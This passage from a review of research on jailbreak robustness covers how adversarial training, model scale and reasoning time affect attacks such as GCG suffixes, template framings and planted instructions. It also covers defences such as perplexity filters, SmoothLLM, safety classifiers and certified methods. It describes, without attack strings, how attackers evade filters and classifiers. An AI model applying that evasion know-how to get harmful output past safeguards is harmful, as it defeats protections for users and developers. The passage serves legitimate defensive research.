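The robustness also has to carry over to attacks the model didn't train on. Models of all sizes that trained against GCG were also more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker put the adversarial tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start of the text, no model kept its protection reliably.

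In one test, training on random suffixes helped small models more than larger ones. The small models' error rate under GCG fell from over 95% to under 75%. Howe and colleagues suggest that a small model can benefit from simply learning to ignore odd suffixes, while a large model, which starts out more robust, needs harder examples to improve.

### What image classifiers say about scale

Adversarial training is most advanced for images, where an attack takes only a few gradient steps. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note that the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 44% to 71% in six years. They estimated that, even for images, further compute would improve adversarial training less than the same increase would improve standard training.

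Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to the results of many training runs. For the best possible training images, it reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Making the network larger shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but E stays however much the developer spends. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%.

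Their own best model reached 74% after more than 10²¹ operations. Reaching human performance with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many, which would keep 25,000 modern processors running for 3,000 years.

People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label. Part of the remaining gap is therefore a fault in the test, since the attack had changed the right answer. Many synonym swaps in text did the same. These estimates apply to one small image dataset and one kind of network, so they don't establish a ceiling for language models. They do show that robustness can keep improving with scale even when continuing to the limit would be far too expensive.

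### When both sides spend more

How much does extra compute help the attacker? Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with the compute spent on an attack, and they fitted a line to it. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the compute, then

log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If a is 0.5, 100 times as much effort multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%, or a rate of 50% to about 91%. When a is smaller, extra effort raises the odds less. Larger models often had a smaller a, but not in every combination of task and attack.

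To compare attack with defence, the researchers asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope s of this line means that

attack compute needed = k × (training compute)^s,

where k depends on the model. If s were 1, doubling the training would double the attacker's bill. In every model they tested, s was below 1.

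Suppose that s is 0.5 and that, after 100 units of adversarial training, an attacker needs 10 units per text to reach a 2% success rate. If the defender quadruples the training to 400 units, the attacker needs 20 units, only twice as many. If both sides instead double their starting amounts, the attacker has 20 units but needs only about 14, so the success rate rises above 2%.

Attackers can still use more compute in total than the developer, because the developer trains the model once, while the attack in this comparison has to start again for each text. With the invented numbers, 300 extra units of training add 10 units to the attack on each text, so the attackers' extra compute exceeds the developer's after 30 texts. A universal suffix would shift the advantage back to the attacker, who could search for it once and reuse it.

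Howe and colleagues also found that as models grew, the lines shifted in the defender's favour, with attacks requiring more compute relative to defence. The slope for any one model stayed below 1, but if the shift continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. They present this as a possibility, and it is a long extrapolation from classifiers facing the attack they trained on. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack changed, though more efficient ways of generating training attacks could improve them.

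### How much of the extra cost is just a bigger network?

A larger model can take more compute to attack even if it is no harder to fool, because testing each candidate suffix requires running the whole network. Howe and colleagues accounted for this by dividing the attacker's compute by the compute used to train the model. All Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the division cancels out the extra compute needed to run a larger network. Larger Pythia models still took more rounds to fool, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

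Ehghaghi and colleagues instead reported the attacker's total bill. They measured how many operations an attack used, on average per request, before it had succeeded on half of the requests. The unit is a TFLOP, or 10¹² operations. Besides GCG, they tested a template attack, which wraps the request in one of a few fixed framings written in advance. Both attacks had up to ten attempts on chat versions of Qwen2.5:

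| Parameters | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% | GCG: success after ten rounds | Templates: TFLOPs to 50% | Templates: success after ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

The cost of GCG rose 20-fold, which looks like a large gain in security. But the model also grew 14-fold, and nearly all of the cost of a round depends on the model's size:

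cost of a round ≈ (128 + 3) × 2 × parameters × tokens.

The 128 is the number of candidate suffixes the attack tests, the 3 covers the gradient, and the 2 is the usual operation count for a forward pass. With 100 tokens, a round takes about 13 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 183 on the largest. The totals in the table therefore equal about one and a half rounds on the smallest model and just over two on the largest. On this estimate, each round takes 14 times as much compute on the largest model, but the attack needs only about 1.4 times as many rounds.

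This estimate is rough because the full formula also counts the compute used for the model's reply and for a judge with eight billion parameters, which reads about 2,000 tokens. At the stated rate, one call to that judge would take 32 TFLOPs, more than the total for the smallest model, so the published totals must count it differently. Any fixed amount of compute added to every attack raises the total proportionally more for the smallest model. If the totals include such an amount, the search effort rose by more than a factor of 1.4. Its inclusion would also help explain why the template attack used less than three times as much compute against a network 14 times as large.

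The success rates don't depend on this accounting. GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger models resisted it somewhat better, while the template attack's rate barely changed. But even on the largest of these models, half of the requests succeeded within the first few rounds, when GCG had changed only one or two tokens of its starting suffix. Because the attacks succeeded so early, these results are weak evidence of how size affects resistance to a long search.

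An attacker can also save compute by building the suffix on a small model and then using it against the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues' transferred suffixes succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 15% of one set of requests and 6% of another. They identify the source model as an eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 in their description of the method, but as the smallest Qwen2.5 in their results and tables. This discrepancy doesn't affect the success rates, but the amount of compute saved depends on which model they used.

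When a model writes the attacks, its capability matters too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable target is therefore safer from a given attacking model, but that advantage may not last when attackers can also use newer models.

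### Later training can undo earlier training

Safety training doesn't simply accumulate. GCG's success rate on the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 was lowest after training on example answers and rose after each later stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the same order with attacks that use readable text:

| Stage of training | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Before any chat training | 100% | 100% |
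| Example answers | 42% | 50% |
| Preferences between answers | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 79% | 90% |

The template attack's success rate differed by 40 points between the safest chat version and the last, although all the versions had the same number of parameters. The difference between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models was five points. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the final training stage may unintentionally weaken a model's tendency to refuse, because it rewards correct answers to problems with a definite solution.

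Safety training can also have uneven effects. The extra safety training that left Qwen3-4B more open to GCG barely helped against template attacks, which succeeded 83% of the time, down from 86%. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that this training used adversarial prompts in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes. The compute the template attack needed to succeed on half of the requests also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so an average hides which categories are easiest to attack.

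### More time to think

A developer can let a model use more compute on each answer instead of making it larger. Reasoning models do this by writing out more intermediate steps before they reply. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They didn't train the models on the attacks or tell them what form the attacks would take.

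Many of the tests used arithmetic. The model had to solve a problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. In one version, the attacker filled the space with dozens of solved problems that all gave 42 as the answer. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any given number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

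When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack's success rate first rose with more reasoning and then fell. With very little reasoning, the model couldn't even carry out the attacker's instruction.

Longer reasoning also helped when a web page contained planted instructions to output a particular word, and in most settings it stopped the attack completely. It helped against soft tokens, which ordinary users can't enter, but attackers could overcome this by using more of them. With enough unrestricted soft tokens, they almost always succeeded.

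Forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

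The lowest reasoning level is clearly the weakest, and the highest took about twice as many attempts. Between those two levels, more reasoning made little difference to the number of attempts. The top three levels resisted the reused prompts about equally well, but people still carried out successful attacks at every level.

Longer reasoning helped little when it was unclear whether the model should answer a request. An attacking model could usually remove the bad intent from a request within a few attempts and get useful information in reply. Zaremba and colleagues argue that such a reply often doesn't break the model's rules, so there is no error for the model to catch by thinking longer. That seems fair for some of their examples, such as a general account of how people have plagiarised in the past. It also means that a model can use reasoning to enforce a clear rule, but not to settle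 what the rule should be.

More reasoning did not always help. When a model reasoned for unusually long at a given setting, the attack tended to succeed more often, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. The researchers also found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to fool. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview.

### Hidden reasoning, exposed reasoning and images

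Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also tested whether longer reasoning makes models harder to attack, using 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length by cutting the reasoning off or, if the model stopped early, telling it to continue. When QwQ-32B's reasoning went from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning hardly changed how often most models refused harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every length. Both results match what Zaremba and colleagues had found on closed models.

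The result reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning itself. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They explain this with a simple formula. If each token has a probability p of being one that the attacker wants, the chance that at least one appears in L tokens is

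1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each token has a 0.0001 chance of being unwanted, the chance that a text contains at least one such token is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This calculation treats tokens as independent. Lengthening a text can add unwanted material but can't remove what is already there, so some decline in robustness follows from how it was measured. Whether the decline matters depends on the attack. An attacker who wants a secret password succeeds fully by seeing it in the reasoning. If a model considers a planted instruction and then rejects it, there may be no harm, unless the model can use tools while it is still reasoning.

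According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), more reasoning lowered the success rate of attacks on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39% when the attacks used photographs altered to fool another company's model. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input, because a model that misperceives an image will reason about the wrong thing.

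In a test of three vision-language models, the effect of telling a model to ignore any text in an image depended on how much adversarial training it had received. Each model had to describe an image while an attacker changed the pixels to make it produce a chosen insult. On the most robust model, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, making the insult much less probable. It made no clear difference to the middle model, and the model without adversarial training did worse with it.

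More recent results on text are mixed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that excessively long reasoning can weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), greater reasoning effort stopped one attack completely on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered its success rate on Google's Gemma 4 26B only from 98.8% to 76.3%. On several other recent models, it gave inconsistent protection or made them more vulnerable. How a developer trains a model to use its reasoning evidently matters as much as how much the model reasons.

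### From small open models to the frontier

Howe and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Ehghaghi and colleagues' largest had about eight billion. The frontier models of 2026 are much larger, have had far more safety training and usually reason before they answer. Developers may also add separate filters. Measurements on the smaller models therefore can't predict the success rate of an attack on a frontier model.

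The finding that size alone doesn't make a model robust holds more widely. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that a multi-turn attack succeeded on at least 97% of harmful requests to a model with 12 billion parameters and to two of the largest open models, with 675 billion and one trillion. The most resistant of the ten models tested was Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the trillion-parameter model. That fits the evidence that training and reasoning matter more than size, although these attacks used readable text rather than suffixes found by a search.

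The computation required would not be enough on its own to protect a very large model from a token search. By Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula, one round of GCG on a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would take about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and 500 rounds about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. At the processor speed in Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate, that is about nine processor-hours, spread over enough machines to hold the model. The main reason an outsider can't run this search on a closed model is that the company keeps the weights private, so the attacker has to rely on queries or on transfer. The template attack needs only queries, and it was almost as successful on larger Qwen2.5 models as on smaller ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer on only one target model, so their results can't show whether larger targets resist it better.

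## Which defences hold up, and how is that tested?

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't rule out attacks that query the model or transfer from another one, so developers add defences. Each defence relies on a property that attacks have had so far. One works only if the attacker's tokens look improbable, and another only if they stop working after a small change to the input. A defence can fail once an attacker finds tokens without that property.

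### Filters for improbable text

GCG usually produces strings that no person would write. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is, and blocks it above some threshold. For a prompt of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, followed by ten suffix tokens, each with a probability of 0.00001. The ordinary part has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix 100,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 25 because the average includes the 90 ordinary tokens. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches of the prompt separately.

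*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested the plain and windowed filters on GCG prompts for five open models, and at most 1% got through. But the plain filter also blocked 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 9%, far too many for a public service. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics are likely to cause such false alarms.

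An attacker can add perplexity to the loss so that the search also favours predictable text. In 2023, GCG could rarely find suffixes that were both predictable and effective. With a small weight on perplexity, 17% of 20-token suffixes and 32% of 10-token suffixes passed the windowed filter, and with a larger weight the attack stopped working. The filter therefore worked partly because the search was weak, and newer optimisers, including those written by AI agents, may do better. The Gemini researchers also found that the filter worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text.

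### Rewriting the prompt, or voting over altered copies

A developer can alter a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. In the 2023 study, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt first cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests without a suffix, but it lowered scores for answers to ordinary prompts by about 10% to 15%. The researchers also showed that an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could find a prompt that made the paraphraser return ten chosen adversarial tokens unchanged.

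Splitting the text into smaller tokens was less disruptive but also less effective. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna to 52%, but it also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%, apparently because safety training had not prepared the model to refuse requests in unusual tokens.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) noticed in *SmoothLLM* that GCG suffixes are fragile. With some kinds of random change, altering a tenth of a suffix's characters brought its success rate below 1%. Their defence has three steps:

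1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a few per cent of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy, and let a judge decide which replies are harmful.
3. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority.

If each copy independently has a probability α of stopping the attack, a majority vote makes the defence stronger when α is above 0.5 and weaker when it is below. With 11 copies and an α of 0.8, the majority is harmless 98.8% of the time. With an α of 0.4, it is harmless only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a single copy.

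With more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1%. Even two copies cut Vicuna's rate to 14%. But each copy requires another run of the model, and the altered characters make ordinary questions harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama-2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The defence worked less well against readable attacks, because a few typos don't destroy their meaning. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of an attack in which a language model rewrites the request. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes altering the copies in ways that preserve their meaning, which should at least reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

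Robey and colleagues also calculated how likely the vote is to stop an attack, on the assumption that a suffix always fails once k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found no such cut-off. For GCG suffixes on Llama-2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that a suffix with k changes fails with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and estimate ε from tests. This is more realistic, but the estimate comes from suffixes that nobody built to survive typos. The result is better read as a forecast for attacks of that kind than as a proof against all attacks.

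### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training has worked well for classifiers, but an assistant's developer would have to run a long token search to produce each training example. Human-written attacks don't require that search, but GCG still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time against a small model trained on them in the 2023 study.

Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the token search by changing the embeddings, which can move in small steps. Their method trains on the sum of two losses:

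worst loss on harmful requests over small embedding changes + loss on ordinary requests.

The first term trains the model to keep refusing under attack, and the second keeps it useful. Finding the embedding changes takes orders of magnitude less compute than searching for tokens. The resulting robustness can extend to attacks that use real tokens.

That extension isn't automatic, because real swaps are large. In the film-review classifier, the nearest token to "great" is 2.2 away, so training on changes of length 1 wouldn't cover any swap of that word. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified attention model to explain why the protection can still carry over. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers mix some real-token attacks into training,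 and cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length can protect against much longer ones.

The method can reduce a model's usefulness more than it improves its security. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of it on Llama-3.1-8B as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads. None gave a better balance of security and usefulness than training on a fixed set of written attacks. In one version, raising the number of attack steps from five to ten lowered the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 45.2% to 25.9%.

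Developers can also target the activations inside the network during training. Latent adversarial training perturbs activations in the same way that other methods perturb embeddings, while a method called circuit breakers teaches the model to divert activations that would lead to harmful output. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that a later attack on embeddings succeeded every time on both models released with circuit breakers. An attacker needs the model's weights to feed in embeddings directly, so this result doesn't show how often an attack using typed tokens would succeed.

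### Classifiers that check the conversation

A separate classifier can catch a harmful reply even when an adversarial suffix has stopped the assistant from refusing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) of Anthropic built such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had language models generate examples of each, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. The second reassesses the reply after every token and can stop generation partway through. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that it mitigates.

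A version trained to block information about chemical weapons refused more than 95% of attacks it hadn't trained on, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. It increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute per reply.

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had got past the earlier design by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the assistant disguise its reply so that it looked innocent on its own. Two of these tricks also made the assistant less accurate: one cut Claude Opus 4's score on a science test from 74.2% to 49%, and the other cut it to 32.3%. The new classifier checks each reply together with its prompt, which makes a disguise easier to spot. Human testers found two serious weaknesses in it in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for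 the old design. The rate is about half, but with only two cases the difference could easily be chance.

The researchers then made the system cheaper by screening all traffic with a small model and sending only the suspicious tenth to a larger one. The small model takes about a third as much compute as the large one, so the total is

1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43

of what the large model would need to check everything. For the final system, they replaced the first check with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the assistant has already computed. This version flagged 0.05% of real traffic and needed less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier.

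In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions from the final system. Experts outside the paid test programme did find such methods for the two-stage version without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort. All these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the results don't carry over to subjects the classifiers were not trained to block.

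### A proof for listed synonyms

A certified defence proves that no edit from a defined set can change a model's answer. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave every word a list of permitted synonyms and let the attacker replace any number of words from these lists. A typical film review then has about 10³¹ possible versions.

For a classifier that adds up word scores, the proof is short. Let w(xᵢ) be the score of word i and b a constant. The text counts as positive if

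b + w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) > 0.

Let mᵢ be the lowest score among word i and its synonyms. No permitted version can score less than b + m₁ + … + mₙ, because no position can contribute less than its own minimum. The attacker can also reach this total, because the choice at one position doesn't affect the others. A positive label is therefore safe against every permitted edit if, and only if,

b + m₁ + … + mₙ > 0.

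Take the text "Charming film, clever plot", with invented scores and b = 0:

| Word | Score | Synonyms and their scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 1.2 | delightful 1.0, enchanting 0.5 | 0.5 |
| film | 0.1 | picture 0.0, movie −0.1 | −0.1 |
| clever | 0.9 | smart 0.7, ingenious 0.3 | 0.3 |
| plot | −0.1 | story 0.0, storyline −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 2.1 | | 0.4 |

There are 3⁴ = 81 versions, and checking 12 scores proves that every version is positive. If b were −0.5, the original would score 1.6 and the worst version, "Enchanting movie, ingenious storyline", would score −0.1, so the calculation would have found a real adversarial example. An attacker limited to three changes would still fail, because the three largest drops, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, leave a score of 0.1.

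### Why the bounds loosen in deep networks

A deep network combines the words, so the worst choice for one word depends on the others. Interval bound propagation gives up the exact answer for a safe estimate. For each number in a word's embedding, it records the lowest value l and the highest value u among the synonyms, and then calculates a range for every number in the next layer. If a layer computes a · z + c, where a is its list of weights and c a constant, the range is

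a · (l + u)/2 + c ± |a| · (u − l)/2.

Repeating this through the network gives a range for the final score. If the whole range is on the correct side of zero, the label is certified.

The estimate loosens because it gives each value its own range without tracking which values can occur together. Suppose a layer turns two numbers (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Applying it twice returns the original a and b, so their true ranges are unchanged after every two layers. But if a and b start with equally wide ranges, the interval calculation multiplies the width by √2 at every layer, and after 12 layers the calculated ranges are 64 times too wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds became too loose to use on BERT.

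Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by training small networks to minimise both the ordinary loss and the worst loss that the bounds allow. The table shows their results for a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews. The share of reviews that the network gets right under every permitted edit lies between its certified accuracy, the lower limit, and its accuracy under a genetic attack, the upper limit.

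| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random synonym swaps added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The two limits are nearly equal in the last row, so a stronger attack could hardly do better. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made training take two to four times as long. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same idea to characters as well as synonyms.

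The developer can't get the guarantee simply by giving all synonyms the same embedding, because chains of near-synonyms connect words with opposite meanings, which would then share an embedding too. In Jia and colleagues' lists, one such chain joined 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good" and "bad".

### What a vote can guarantee

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a closed box and proves something about a vote instead. One version hides most of the words at random, classifies many such copies, and returns the commonest label. If a text has n words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes r, a copy is unaffected unless it shows a changed word. The share of affected copies is

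Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. With two labels, if the correct one had a share p of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least p − Δ, so the answer can't change as long as p − Δ > 1/2.

For a text of 20 words with two changes, showing two words per copy gives Δ = 0.195, so a label with more than 69.5% of the vote is safe. Showing ten words gives Δ = 0.763, and even a unanimous vote does not guarantee that the label is safe. The guarantee therefore requires hiding so many words that the classifier may no longer classify the copies accurately. It also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, because a program can test only a sample of the possible copies.

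*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) presents smoothing methods as having an advantage over interval bounds because they work with any network. The causal intervention study, which smooths a model's internal representation of a text, reached a certified accuracy of 90.58% on Yelp reviews and 76.45% on IMDB. SAFER, an earlier method that votes over random synonym swaps, lowered ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%.

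### Why appended suffixes escape these proofs

All of these figures depend on a list of permitted edits, but a suffix can contain any token. In the four-word example, if some word in the vocabulary scores −3, appending it once lowers the total from 2.1 to −0.9. Longer suffixes can lower the score without limit, so no margin is large enough.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) partly solved this problem in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their method, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has appended no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. So if the filter flags the original request on its own, erase-and-check is certain to block that request with any suffix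 of up to d tokens, however the attacker found the suffix.

With d = 20 and Llama-2 as the filter, the method certified 92% of harmful requests and let 97% of safe ones through. A small classifier trained for the task reached 100% and 98%. Measuring the certified rates required no attack, since they are the filter's accuracy on plain requests.

The proof covers only adversarial additions of up to 20 tokens, and only harmful requests that the filter would catch without them. The defence is also limited by compute, because the number of checks grows quickly when the added tokens could be anywhere in the prompt. A suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, but a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt takes roughly 1,000. If the tokens can be scattered, allowing for just three takes 20,876. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the shortened versions, which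 still caught more than 90% of GCG prompts but no longer guaranteed detection.

### Testing against someone who knows the defence

Without a proof that a defence works, a developer has to test it by attacking it, and a fixed set of old attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. Tuck and Verma trained a detector that hides a text's most influential words one by one and measures how far the text's embedding moves. They tested it on attacks that were not designed to evade it. Against three existing attacks on classifiers, its accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. But when they trained it on character edits and tested it on BERT-Attack's word swaps, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.94 to 0.65.

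An adaptive attack is designed to get past the specific defence being tested. Derya and Sunar used adaptive attacks to raise the success rate against one detector, reported as 0% in some settings, to as much as 53%. Against their own replacement, the best adaptive attack succeeded 7% of the time, at 13 times the compute. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%.

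A successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the testers missed something, as with the early token searches on Vicuna. The 7% figure deserves some caution because the people who designed that defence also designed the attack on it.

Defenders reply that a defence can be useful even if an expert can break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defences should aim to make attacks not worthwhile for a realistic attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left that question aside, giving their attackers ample compute and testing only whether each defence could be broken. The 2023 study of simple defences made a similar case for limiting attackers' compute, because a token search takes five or six orders of magnitude more compute than an attack on an image.

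The reply is sound, but a defence should be judged by the easiest attack that works against it. A filter that makes GCG harder adds little if a readable template gets through in a few tries. Attackers can also reuse a universal suffix on many prompts, which reduces the computation needed for each one, and better search methods reduce it further over time. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence shouldn't count as computationally secure if a day's work on a cluster of processors can break it. By this standard, a 13-fold increase is useful but hardly a lasting barrier.

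In the 2026 evaluations, Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming tested a system meant for commercial use, but the figures combine all the methods the testers chose and give no separate success rate for optimised token sequences. Ehghaghi and colleagues' short GCG runs and Derya and Sunar's runs of 600 rounds both targeted small open models. Their results can't show how often a long search would find a suffix that gets past both a frontier assistant and its classifiers, how much compute that would take, or whether a suffix built on open models would transfer to the combined system.
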